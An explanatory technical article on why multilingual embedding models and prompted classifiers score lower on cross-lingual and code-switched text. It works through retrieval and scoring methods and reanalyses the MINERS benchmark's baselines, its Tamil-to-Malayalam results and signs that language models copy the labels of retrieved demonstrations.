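# Cross-lingual and code-switched performance gaps in multilingual embedding models and in-context classifiers

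## How the models work and what counts as a gap

A multilingual embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together, whatever language they are in. Search engines use these vectors to find documents, and some classifiers use them to find labelled texts that resemble a new one. An in-context classifier is a general language model that assigns a label by following an instruction in its prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples (demonstrations). Both kinds of system tend to do best when everything is in one language. Scores usually fall when the query and the documents are in different languages, and often when one sentence mixes languages (code-switching). This drop is the performance gap, and its size depends on the model, the task and the baseline score.

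Suppose a speaker of German and English wants to know whether a common European currency is worth having. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *MiLQ*, a set of mixed-language search queries, illustrate three ways to type the question:

- What are the advantages and disadvantages of a single European currency?
- Was sind die Advantages und Disadvantages einer single European Currency?
- Was sind die Vorteile und Nachteile einer einheitlichen europäischen Währung?

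If the documents are in English, an engine that matches words can work well with the first query, and the mixed query still contains the five words that carry the topic. The German query shares only "was" and "die" with ordinary English text, so an article about mortality could outrank one about the euro. If the documents are in German, the mixed query works poorly because "was", "sind", "die", "und" and "einer" occur everywhere and have nothing to do with currencies.

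A search engine built on an embedding model can match a query to a document even when they share no words. A perfect model would give the three queries the same vector, so they would produce the same list of results. Real models fall short of that by different amounts.

### From a text to a ranked list

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's embedding model of the same name turns a text into a vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Twenty-four transformer layers then revise each token's vector using all the others, so "die" can have different vectors in a German sentence and an English one. The model averages the revised vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length one.

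Query and document go through the network separately, each with a short prefix that marks its role. An engine can therefore compute the vectors of all its documents in advance and encode only the query when it arrives. It ranks the documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product.

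This example uses invented vectors of two numbers instead of 768. The English query is at (0.6, 0.8), an article on the euro at (0.8, 0.6) and an article on German grammar at (0, 1). The query's similarity is 0.96 to the euro article and 0.80 to the grammar article, so the right article ranks first. If the model places the mixed query at (0.28, 0.96), the similarities become 0.80 and 0.96 and the grammar article ranks first, although neither article has changed.

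### How contrastive training shapes the vectors

Nothing in this procedure guarantees that "Währung" lands near "currency". That has to come from training, and the usual training signal is InfoNCE, a loss function that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Each training query comes with one right document, the positive, and a number of wrong ones, the negatives. In the form that text models use, the loss for one query is

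L = −log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, dⱼ)/τ) ]

where d⁺ is the positive and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. With one positive at 0.8 and one negative at 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives the positive a probability of only 0.55, while a temperature of 0.05 gives it 0.98. Training lowers the loss by moving the query towards its own document and away from the others.

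The negatives usually don't have to be collected separately, since the documents that belong to the other queries in the same batch can serve as wrong answers. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) reports a first training stage that used such negatives, with about a billion text pairs in batches of 32,000. A model that could not tell 32,000 candidates apart would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Most random negatives are easy to reject, however, so later stages add hard negatives, which are passages that resemble an answer but are not one. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, used an existing model to collect the 2,048 nearest passages for each English training query. They kept ten wrong ones after filtering and sampled seven of those at each step.

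InfoNCE trains a model to make only the distinctions that the pairs and negatives require. If every pair stays within one language, the model is never directly trained to match a German question with an English passage. Sourty and colleagues therefore built cross-lingual pairs by replacing the document with its translation into another language. These pairs make up a quarter of their multilingual pre-training data.

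Negatives can also work against this aim. Schechter Vera and colleagues remove only identical duplicates from the negatives, so if a translation of the right passage were elsewhere in the batch, the loss would treat it as a wrong answer and push it away from the query. The researchers also count the batch's other queries as negatives, to stop queries and documents from settling in separate regions of the space. InfoNCE is only part of their training method. In the first, text-only stage, the model learns almost entirely by copying the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, so some of its behaviour across languages may come from that larger model.

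### Cross-encoders, late interaction and BM25

A cross-encoder takes the query and the document together as one input, lets every word in one affect the representation of every word in the other, and outputs a relevance score. This is usually more accurate than comparing separately computed vectors, but far slower, because the engine can't process documents before the query arrives. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences means scoring nearly 50 million pairs. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reported that this takes 65 hours with BERT as a cross-encoder and about five seconds with separate vectors. Search engines therefore tend to use a faster method to pick perhaps a hundred candidates, which the cross-encoder then reorders.

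Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, proposed late interaction as a compromise. The model still encodes query and document separately, so the engine can still store document vectors, but it keeps one vector for each token. For every query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these maxima:

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

As an invented example, suppose "single" and "Currency" match words in an English passage with similarities of 0.90 and 0.95, adding 1.85 to the score. The German words "einheitlichen" and "Währung" might reach only 0.60 and 0.70, adding 1.30. This method can match each English word in a mixed query separately, whereas an ordinary embedding model must first combine the German and English words into a single vector.

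BM25 is much older and involves no neural network. It treats a text as a bag of words and adds up a weight for each query term t that occurs in the document:

score(q, d) = Σₜ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d|/avgdl) ]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The factor idf(t) is larger for rarer terms. The constant k₁ sets how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and b sets how strongly document length matters. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) gives the standard account of the method. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a test of multilingual retrievers, sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75. At those values, in a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its idf by 1, two by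 about 1.4 and ten by just under 2. BM25 cannot connect "Währung" with "currency", but it can still do respectably on a code-switched query if the switched words are the ones the documents use.

*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs all four families on the same code-switched queries, so its results can be used to check whether the gap occurs with one way of matching or with all of them.

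### Classifying without further training

Both methods in this part use models as they are. Winata, Zhang and Adelani (2024), in *MINERS*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 languages, apply them side by side. Nearest-neighbour classification needs only an embedding model and some labelled texts:

1. Encode every labelled text and store the vectors.
2. Encode the new text with the same model.
3. Find the k labelled texts whose vectors are closest to it.
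4. Assign the label that most of them carry.

With k = 5, a film review is classified as negative if three of its nearest neighbours are labelled negative and two positive. Winata and colleagues measure closeness by Euclidean distance. For vectors of length one, this ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 · sim.

The vote makes this method fairly robust to shifts in the new text's vector. A shift can replace several neighbours without changing the label, while the same shift might push the correct result out of first place in a search engine. But if a model groups texts by language, all the neighbours of a German–English review may be other German–English reviews, whether positive or negative, so the vote carries little information about sentiment.

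An in-context classifier receives a prompt and needs no vectors of its own. Winata and colleagues build the prompt and read off the answer as follows:

1. State the task in an instruction.
2. Add the demonstrations, each with its label, if there are any.
3. List the permitted labels.
4. Add the text to classify.
5. Compute the probability of each label as the continuation of the prompt, adjust it for the label's length in tokens, and choose the most probable label.

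The adjustment in the last step is needed because a three-token label's probability is the product of three probabilities, so it would otherwise tend to score lower than a one-token label. When a model does not expose its probabilities, Winata and colleagues have it generate the label as text.

An embedding model selects the demonstrations using the same search as nearest-neighbour classification, so a score with demonstrations depends on both that model and the classifier. The prompt template is in English for every language, so even a test with German texts and German demonstrations puts two languages into one prompt.

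### Four settings and the mixed-language collection

Winata and colleagues distinguish four settings. The table gives an example of each for classification and extends the same distinctions to search.

| Setting | Classification | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | German text, German labelled examples | German query, German documents |
| Cross-lingual | German text, English labelled examples | German query, English documents |
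| Code-switched | German–English text, German–English labelled examples | German–English query, English or German documents |
| Cross-lingual code-switched | German–English text, French labelled examples | German–English query, French documents |

In all the search examples, the documents share one language. A mixed-language collection contains documents in several languages. In *Neural Approaches to Multilingual Information Retrieval*, Lawrie, Yang and colleagues (2022) use "multilingual retrieval" only for producing one ranked list from such a collection. They note that other researchers have used the term for either monolingual or cross-lingual search repeated in several languages. Their definition does not cover code-switched queries.

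Pooling documents in different languages makes a new kind of ranking error possible. Suppose a model scores every English document 0.1 too low whenever the query is German. This does not change the ranking in an all-English collection, because every document loses the same amount. In a pool of English and German documents, however, it can place a mediocre German document above the best English one.

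### Describing a mixture

Code-switched sentences usually take their grammar from one language, the matrix language, and include words from another, the embedded language. The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton developed this account. In "Was sind die Advantages und Disadvantages einer single European Currency?" the matrix language is German, because German provides the verb, the articles and the word order, and "einer" has the feminine ending that "Währung" ("currency") would require. Zeng and colleagues' query "Should teachers get 终身教职?", which asks about tenure, has English as its matrix language and one embedded Chinese term. Tests built from these two kinds of sentence cover slightly different behaviour.

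How much a text mixes is a separate matter. Das and Gambäck (2014) introduced the Code-Mixing Index for this purpose in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, a study of English–Bengali and English–Hindi chat messages. The formula is

CMI = 100 × (1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u))

where wᵢ is the number of words in language i, max(wᵢ) is the count for the language with the most words, n is the total number of tokens, and u is the number of tokens that belong to no language, such as numerals. If every token is of that last sort, the index is 0. The example query has five German words (was, sind, die, und, einer) and five English ones (advantages, disadvantages, single, European, currency). Leaving out the question mark, that gives 100 × (1 − 5/10) = 50.

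For two languages, the maximum under this formula is 50. Kim and colleagues, however, always put the word count for the user's native language in the numerator, even when that language has fewer words, so their values can exceed 50. Their German title queries average 61.8. The index also depends on who or what labels the words. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, which labeled "Catastrophe" as English in an entirely French query, giving that query a score of 25. The index doesn't account for word order either. Five German words followed by five English ones would also score 50, even though they contain only one switch and the example has several.

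### Accuracy, F1, nDCG@10 and Hits@k

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. F1 measures performance on one label at a time. It combines precision (P), the share of texts given that label that actually belong to it, with recall (R), the share of texts belonging to the label that the classifier finds: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a set contains twelve negative reviews and a classifier labels ten reviews as negative, six of them correctly, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55. Researchers often average F1 over the labels, so that poor performance on a rare label lowers the score as much as poor performance on a frequent one.

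Search needs scores that take account of order. Hits@k is the share of queries with at least one relevant passage among the top k results. The more common nDCG@10 also rewards a relevant document for standing higher in the list. *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives the version for documents that are either relevant (r = 1) or not (r = 0):

DCG@10 = Σᵢ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (the highest DCG@10 possible for that query)

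Suppose the collection holds three relevant documents for the currency question, and the engine returns one at rank 2 and another at rank 5 but misses the third.

| Rank | Relevant? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1 / log₂ 3 = 0.63 |
| 5 | yes | 1 / log₂ 6 = 0.39 |
| all others | no | 0 |

The sum is 1.02. A perfect list would have the three relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. nDCG@10 is therefore 1.02 / 2.13, or 0.48, which many papers print as 48. For this query, Hits@1 is 0 and Hits@5 is 1. If the first relevant document moved up from rank 2 to rank 1, nDCG@10 would rise to 0.65 and Hits@5 would stay at 1. When judges grade relevance on a scale, 2^grade − 1 replaces rᵢ, as in the formula that Jang and colleagues use.

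A point of nDCG@10 means different things in different collections. Among Zeng and colleagues' datasets, HumanEval, a code-search task, has one relevant document per query, so moving that document from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the query's score from 100 to 63. TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, has nearly 500 relevant documents per query on average, so a search engine can replace one relevant paper with another and keep the same score.

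### The reference condition

A gap is a score minus the score in a reference condition, and no gap has a meaning until one knows the reference. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, take the score on code-switched queries and subtract the score on the original English ones, so that a negative number is a loss. Here are invented results for the three currency queries, all on the same English documents:

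| Query | nDCG@10 | Gap against the English query | Gap against the German query |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 0 | +20 |
| Mixed | 52 | −8 | +12 |
| German | 40 | −20 | 0 |

The mixed query scores 52, which is eight points below the English query's 60 and twelve above the German query's 40. The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have typed, so mixing hurts someone who could easily have written in English but helps someone who would have written in German. Percentages can add to the confusion, since a loss of eight points from 60 is also a loss of 13%.

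The reference also includes the language of the documents. When the original queries and the documents are both in English, code-switching a query mixes languages and also replaces some of the English, which is usually the language with the most training data. Zeng and colleagues added a test with Chinese queries and Chinese documents to separate these two effects, because code-switching in that test adds English to the query.

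The cleanest comparison changes only the language and keeps the information need, documents and relevance judgements fixed. Many published gaps do not meet that standard. If a monolingual average comes from classifying news topics and a code-switched average comes from classifying sentiment in social media posts, part of the difference is due to the tasks. The majority baseline, the score from always predicting the most frequent label, can also differ between the datasets, so an accuracy of 60% may be good on one and worthless on the other.

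## A benchmark that tests embedding models and prompted classifiers together

The MINERS benchmark has both of these problems (different tasks and different majority baselines), but it is still a good place to start. Winata and colleagues tested embedding models and in-context classifiers in the same settings, so readers can use their tables to compare a retriever's gap with the gap of a language model that takes its demonstrations from that retriever.

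Winata and colleagues published MINERS in November 2024, and better models have since replaced the ones they tested. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) compared open embedding models on a later leaderboard. Multilingual E5-large, one of the strongest open models in MINERS, fell into the lowest of three groups of models on French clustering (sorting texts into groups without labels). The scores below date from 2024, but the difficulties in interpreting them would arise with newer models too.

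### Eleven datasets in four settings

Besides nearest-neighbour and in-context classification, MINERS includes bitext retrieval, the task of finding a sentence's translation among many candidates. Given the Indonesian "Saya suka kucing", a model should place "I like cats" nearer than "I hate dogs". MINERS scores this task with F1.

| Dataset | Languages | Task | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUCC | 5 | Bitext retrieval | Cross-lingual |
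| Tatoeba | 113 | Bitext retrieval | Cross-lingual |
| NusaT | 12 | Bitext retrieval | Cross-lingual |
| NusaX | 12 | Bitext retrieval, sentiment | Monolingual, cross-lingual |
| NollySenti | 5 | Bitext retrieval, sentiment | Monolingual, cross-lingual |
| SIB-200 | 205 | Topic | Monolingual, cross-lingual |
| MASSIVE | 51 | Intent of a request | Monolingual, cross-lingual |
| LinCE MT | Hindi–English | Bitext retrieval | Code-switched |
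| PHINC | Hindi–English | Bitext retrieval | Code-switched |
| LinCE SA | Spanish–English | Sentiment | Code-switched |
| FIRE 2020 | Tamil–English, Malayalam–English | Sentiment | Code-switched, cross-lingual code-switched |

For classification, the monolingual and cross-lingual settings share four datasets, and the code-switched setting uses two others. The last and hardest setting has one pair, with labelled texts in Tamil–English and texts to classify in Malayalam–English.

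The benchmark takes embeddings from eleven models, nine open and two commercial (from Cohere and OpenAI). Most had some training to give translations or paraphrases similar vectors. XLM-R, in two sizes, and Glot-500 had none; they are general language models trained to fill in missing words. The benchmark also tests fourteen language models as in-context classifiers, from BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters to GPT-4o.

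### Finding translations

| Model | Cross-lingual average | Code-switched average | LinCE MT | PHINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 83.90 | 52.03 | 34.36 | 69.70 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 76.35 | 49.97 | 34.32 | 65.63 |
| Cohere Embed v3 | 76.39 | 53.25 | 34.44 | 72.07 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 69.02 | 68.73 | 46.60 | 90.87 |
| XLM-R base | 17.79 | 10.61 | 4.15 | 17.06 |

LaBSE, an embedding model trained partly on translation pairs, is the best single model at cross-lingual retrieval but loses 32 points on code-switched text. OpenAI's model loses only 0.3 points, partly because one dataset lowers its cross-lingual average, the baseline for this comparison. On that dataset, NollySenti, which contains film reviews in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, OpenAI's model scores 35.84 and LaBSE 80.52. Without NollySenti, the OpenAI model's cross-lingual average would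 be 77.3 and its gap 8.6 points.

Scores also differ between the two code-switched sets, both of which pair English with Hindi–English text. For *PHINC*, Srivastava and Singh (2020) had annotators translate 13,738 Hindi–English sentences into English by hand. OpenAI's model scores 44 points higher on PHINC than on LinCE MT, a larger difference than LaBSE's whole gap. When the right translation can be any of the five nearest candidates instead of only the nearest, the same model's score rises from 46.60 to 74.92 on LinCE MT, but only from 90.87 to 94.64 on PHINC. So on LinCE MT, the right translation often ranked just below a wrong one. This would happen if the set contained many similar sentences, which would make it hard in any language.

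MINERS has no plain-Hindi version of either set, so readers cannot tell how much of LaBSE's loss comes from the mixing itself and how much from informal spelling, slang or the choice of sentences. OpenAI's advantage could also come from training on code-switched text, but Winata and colleagues could not find out what such text the commercial models had seen.

Using a non-English sentence to find its English translation works better than the reverse in only six of twelve comparisons (six models on two datasets), although Winata and colleagues conclude that it tends to work better. Four of those six comparisons involve XLM-R, and for E5-large and Cohere's model the reverse direction is slightly better on both datasets. Combining models helps more clearly. A weighted sum of the distances from LaBSE and E5-large scores 84.72 cross-lingually and 56.47 on code-switched text, better than either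 model alone. The researchers tried two weightings and reported the better one, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

### Voting among neighbours

The table below shows the classification averages with ten neighbours. The first row is a conventional alternative, XLM-R base trained further (fine-tuned) on each dataset's labelled texts.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Code-switched | Cross-lingual code-switched |
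|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base, fine-tuned | 79.55 | 65.92 | 62.28 | 34.64 |
| LaBSE | 73.46 | 72.73 | 60.64 | 41.10 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 77.52 | 71.08 | 61.92 | 41.99 |
| Cohere Embed v3 | 78.56 | 72.67 | 62.12 | 42.36 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 73.97 | 67.13 | 62.77 | 40.50 |
| XLM-R base | 63.62 | 47.59 | 58.25 | 41.02 |

The fairest comparison in MINERS is between the first and second columns, because the datasets stay the same while the labelled texts change from the test text's own language to English. The monolingual average also includes English itself, which raises it a little. With English labelled texts, LaBSE loses 0.7 points, E5-large 6.4 and XLM-R base without fine-tuning 16.0, so the cross-lingual gap depends heavily on how a model was trained.

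How well English examples work also depends on the task. With them, E5-large falls from 88.00 to 77.50 on NollySenti, even though that dataset has 1,302 labelled reviews in English and only 410 each in Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin. On SIB-200, which tests recognition of topics such as sports and politics, it rises slightly from 71.91 to 72.33. English examples are evidently good enough for recognising topics, but less so for judging reviews.

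The right half of the table shows the main result, E5-large's drop from 77.52 to 61.92 and then to 41.99. The eleven models' scores span 17 points in the monolingual column and 29 in the cross-lingual one, but only 5.5 and 3.3 points in the last two. XLM-R base, which finds few translations and groups sentences largely by language, ends up level with LaBSE. Because such different models do equally well on this test, it may have little to do with the quality of their vectors.

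### Correcting for the majority baseline

Always answering "positive" earns 53.90 on FIRE 2020 and 55.78 on LinCE SA. On MASSIVE, with its roughly 60 possible intents, the most frequent label earns only 7.03. A simple correction puts each dataset on a common scale:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The result is 0 for a classifier that does no better than a constant answer, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for one that does worse than a constant answer. These are the values for E5-large with ten neighbours:

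| Setting | Dataset | Baseline | Score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | MASSIVE | 7.03 | 79.02 | 0.77 |
| Monolingual | NollySenti | 50.00 | 88.00 | 0.76 |
| Monolingual | NusaX | 18.44 | 71.15 | 0.65 |
| Monolingual | SIB-200 | 25.00 | 71.91 | 0.63 |
| Cross-lingual | MASSIVE | 7.03 | 73.09 | 0.71 |
| Cross-lingual | NollySenti | 50.00 | 77.50 | 0.55 |
| Cross-lingual | NusaX | 18.44 | 61.40 | 0.53 |
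| Cross-lingual | SIB-200 | 25.00 | 72.33 | 0.63 |
| Code-switched | FIRE 2020 | 53.90 | 65.30 | 0.25 |
| Code-switched | LinCE SA | 55.78 | 58.53 | 0.06 |
| Cross-lingual code-switched | FIRE 2020, Tamil to Malayalam | 41.91 | 41.99 | 0.001 |

The averages for the four settings are 0.70, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.00. E5-large's code-switched score is four fifths of its monolingual score before the correction but only about a fifth after it, because high baselines had made the code-switched results look better than they were.

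Code-switching may not be the cause of the larger drop. Two of the four monolingual datasets don't test sentiment. Without them, the values are still 0.76 and 0.65 for monolingual sentiment, against 0.25 and 0.06 for code-switched sentiment. But the code-switched texts are YouTube comments and tweets, and FIRE 2020 has the extra labels "Mixed" and "Unknown". NusaX reports F1 averaged over the labels, so its corrected value isn't strictly comparable with the others. A classifier can also score below the baseline and still be useful, for example if it finds many negative comments but mislabels some positive ones.

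The tweets in LinCE SA, where the corrected score is very low, come from a competition described in *SemEval-2020 Task 9* (Patwa, Aguilar and colleagues, 2020). *C1 at SemEval-2020 Task 9* (2020), which describes one entry, reports that most of the Spanish–English tweets are positive. The best system in the competition reached an F1 of 80.6, on a different split from the one in MINERS, so a trained model can learn these labels. The fine-tuned XLM-R in MINERS apparently did not learn them. Its accuracy on LinCE SA is 55.78, exactly the baseline, which suggests that it answered "positive" every time. XLM-R's code-switched average of 62.28 is therefore a weak standard for judging the embedding models.

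### From Tamil to Malayalam

The corrected score of 0.001 is based on 1,348 YouTube comments about film trailers, which Chakravarthi, Jose and colleagues (2020) collected for *A Sentiment Analysis Dataset for Code-Mixed Malayalam-English*. Some mix languages within a word, as in "familyaayi", which adds a Malayalam ending to the English "family" to mean "with family". Of these test comments, 565 are positive, so always answering "Positive" gives the baseline of 41.91. E5-large's score of 41.99 corresponds to 566 correct answers, one more than the baseline.

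Even that baseline is slightly too easy to beat. Winata and colleagues merged neutral comments and comments not written in Malayalam under the label "Unknown". The Malayalam test set has 398 neutral comments and 177 not in Malayalam, so "Unknown", with 575, is more common there than "Positive". The published baseline predicts "Positive" because that is the most frequent label in the Tamil training data. Always predicting "Unknown" would score 42.66. Of the eleven embedding models, only multilingual E5-base beats this, scoring 42.73, again a difference of a single comment.

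The results with a single neighbour are no better. The Tamil comments come from Chakravarthi, Muralidaran and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus Creation for Sentiment Analysis in Code-Mixed Tamil-English Text*. After merging, the two sets have these proportions:

| Label | Tamil comments | Malayalam test comments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67.1% | 41.9% |
| Negative | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Mixed | 11.4% | 5.2% |
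| Unknown | 8.6% | 42.7% |

A program that ignored the text of a Malayalam comment and gave it the label of a random Tamil comment would be right about 34% of the time (multiply the two shares in each row and add the products). With one neighbour, E5-large is right 35.91% of the time, and the eleven models average 33.4%.

E5-large's score rises from 35.91 with one neighbour to 40.28 with five and 41.99 with ten. Random neighbours would produce a similar rise for this pair, though Winata and colleagues present such increases as a benefit of retrieving more examples. As more Tamil comments are counted, "Positive" is more often the majority label, and the score moves towards the 41.91 that a classifier would get by always answering "Positive".

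The Malayalam comments are not unusually hard to classify. When Chakravarthi and colleagues trained a BERT model on the Malayalam training set, it chose among five labels instead of four and still labelled 78% of the same 1,348 comments correctly, a corrected score of about 0.62. The failure must come from the transfer from Tamil, and some reasons for it have little to do with embeddings. The share of comments labelled "Unknown" is five times as high in the Malayalam set as in the Tamil set. The Tamil labels are also noisier. Agreement between annotators is 0.66 for the Tamil set and 0.89 for the Malayalam set, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

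The two sets also define "Unknown" in incompatible ways. In the Tamil study, Chakravarthi and colleagues had annotators mark comments in other Indian languages as "Other language", which became part of "Unknown". A Malayalam comment in the Tamil set would therefore have been labeled "Unknown", whatever its sentiment. A classifier that learned the Tamil labels perfectly could label every comment in the Malayalam test "Unknown".

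Some of the comments don't switch languages. Chakravarthi and colleagues give an example written entirely in Tamil words in the Roman alphabet, and *Findings of the Sentiment Analysis of Dravidian Languages in Code-Mixed Text* (2021), an overview of a later competition, lists similar Malayalam comments. A model trained mostly on these languages in their own scripts could do poorly on such comments even though they contain no mixing. The hardest column in MINERS is evidence that sentiment labels did not carry over from this Tamil set to this Malayalam set, but it can't support a general estimate of how well embeddings transfer between code-switched languages.

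### Prompting with no demonstration and with one

The in-context results leave out MASSIVE, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages above. On the three remaining monolingual datasets, E5-large with ten neighbours averages 77.0. In each cell below, the first number is the score without a demonstration, and the second is the score with one demonstration selected by E5-large.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Code-switched | Cross-lingual code-switched |
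|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.92 → 82.24 | 79.15 → 80.95 | 53.48 → 57.14 | 53.04 → 49.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.10 → 71.01 | 65.13 → 71.56 | 54.32 → 57.13 | 45.18 → 42.73 |
| Aya-101 13B | 78.65 → 81.00 | 77.72 → 80.20 | 42.29 → 50.90 | 26.26 → 36.20 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62.40 → 74.85 | 60.41 → 69.61 | 52.72 → 54.12 | 36.05 → 35.68 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 53.20 → 74.08 | 51.78 → 73.19 | 36.32 → 57.44 | 9.50 → 39.09 |

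The names of the settings are misleading when the prompt has no demonstration, because it then contains no labelled text in another language to transfer from. GPT-4o's scores of 79.92 and 79.15 appear to differ only because the cross-lingual average leaves out English. Its 53.04 in the last column is its accuracy on the Malayalam comments, which also make up half of its FIRE 2020 result in the code-switched column.

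From that, we can work out the Tamil score. GPT-4o averages 49.89 on FIRE 2020 without a demonstration, so its accuracy on Tamil must be about 46.7. Always answering "Positive" would score 65.9 there. GPT-4o is thus 19 points below the baseline in Tamil and 11 above it in Malayalam, so it does better in the supposedly hardest setting. Some of these scores may mean little. For example, Gemma 1.1 7B scores 55.78 on LinCE SA without a demonstration, which is again exactly what always answering "positive" would score.

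One demonstration raises GPT-4o's score in the first three settings and lowers it in the last. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Command-R, Aya-23 and mT0 all beat the 41.91 baseline on the Malayalam comments without a demonstration, and all five score lower when the prompt includes a Tamil comment. The models that improve a lot on the Malayalam comments, such as BLOOMZ 3B, started far below the baseline.

Winata and colleagues also varied how similar the demonstrations were to the text. On NusaX, all three BLOOMZ models did better as the demonstrations became more similar. A similar demonstration could show the model how to do the task, or it could be more likely to have the right label, so that the model does better by repeating it.

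### Signs that language models copy the retrieved label

A language model that always copied the label of its one demonstration, whatever the comment, would score the same as nearest-neighbour classification with k = 1, which is 35.91 for E5-large on the Malayalam comments. With one demonstration retrieved by E5-large, eight of the fourteen language models score between 35.16 and 39.09. Without a demonstration, the same eight range from 9.50 (BLOOMZ 3B) to 43.18 (Aya-23 8B). The demonstration moves both low and high scores towards 35.91, which suggests that these models often copy the label. This is an inference from the tables of Winata and colleagues, who did not test it.

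Changing the retriever provides a further check, because a copying model should move with it. For several language models the tables include demonstrations from three retrievers. These are the scores on the Malayalam comments:

| Retriever | Its own k = 1 score | BLOOMZ 560M | BLOOMZ 3B | Aya-23 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 32.94 | 33.61 | 37.46 | 36.42 | 34.94 | 42.14 |
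| Cohere Embed v3 | 35.68 | 35.98 | 38.58 | 37.17 | 37.02 | 41.84 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 35.91 | 36.35 | 39.09 | 38.50 | 35.68 | 42.73 |

BLOOMZ 560M scores within 0.7 points of each retriever. BLOOMZ 3B and Aya-23 score a few points higher but keep the same order, while Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo change the order.

BLOOMZ 560M also scores about what it would get by copying the demonstration's label when the demonstration is in the same language or mixture as the text. With E5-large as retriever, it scores 57.94 on FIRE 2020 and 50.56 on LinCE SA, where copying would give 58.25 and 51.00. Without a demonstration it scored 55.41 on LinCE SA, so adding one lowered its score to about the level of copying. Copying can also be sensible. In one published prompt, the comment to classify is "Sunny chechiye kaanan vannathu njan maathram aano", and the demonstration, labelled "Positive", is almost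 the same comment in a different order and spelling.

Several results don't fit. GPT-4o scores 49.26, well above 35.91, although the Tamil demonstration does lower its score from 53.04, about a fifth of the way to 35.91. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Command-R and mT0 score 42.73, 41.99 and 42.36, close to what a model would score by always answering "Positive", so their accuracy is little evidence of how they choose. The two XGLM models score 12.83 and 10.39, near the 10.2% share of negative comments, so they may be answering "Negative" almost regardless of the example.

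Cross-lingual NusaX is the hardest exception to explain. Copying labels from E5-large's nearest English text should give 40.73, yet BLOOMZ 560M reaches 66.41 with E5-large as its retriever. The scores nearly match with LaBSE (63.57 against 63.65) and with Cohere's model (65.02 against 65.29). Either something about E5-large's neighbours on this dataset led BLOOMZ to do more than copy labels, or the two experiments used different neighbours.

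Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence of copying than equal answers would be, since two classifiers can both be right 36% of the time on different comments. Winata and colleagues offer their logs and prompts for download, so anyone could count how often each prediction matches the label in the prompt. If the copying explanation holds, the code-switched gap of a model like BLOOMZ 560M is largely the gap of the embedding model that retrieves its demonstrations. The remedy would then be a better retriever, or no demonstration when the only labelled texts are in another language.

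### What the averages can support

Winata and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour classification is competitive with fine-tuning. Averaged over the four settings, E5-large beats the fine-tuned XLM-R by 63.13 to 60.60. However, each setting counts for a quarter of the average, so the single Tamil–Malayalam pair counts as much as all four monolingual datasets together. That pair contributes 1.84 of the 2.53 points in E5-large's lead, because E5-large is one comment above the baseline there and the fine-tuned model is further below it. Over the six datasets in the monolingual and code-switched settings, the fine-tuned model leads by 73.79 to 72.32. E5-large has a real advantage of about five points in the ordinary cross-lingual setting.

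This sensitivity is common in embedding benchmarks. *MMTEB* (2025), a larger suite that includes BUCC and the NusaX sentiment data, supplies the scores for the leaderboard that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues examined. They recalculated the rankings using fifteen ways of combining scores and different selections of datasets, and found that only a small group of models stayed strong across tasks. A plain average treats accuracy and F1 as if they were the same unit and gives two nearly redundant datasets full weight each.

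Averages over languages hide differences too. On SIB-200, Winata and colleagues found the highest accuracy for languages in the Latin alphabet, but also the widest spread. Accuracy was lowest for texts in N'Ko, Ol Chiki, Tibetan and Tifinagh script, so a monolingual average of 71.91 is a poor guide to how well a model will classify Tibetan news.

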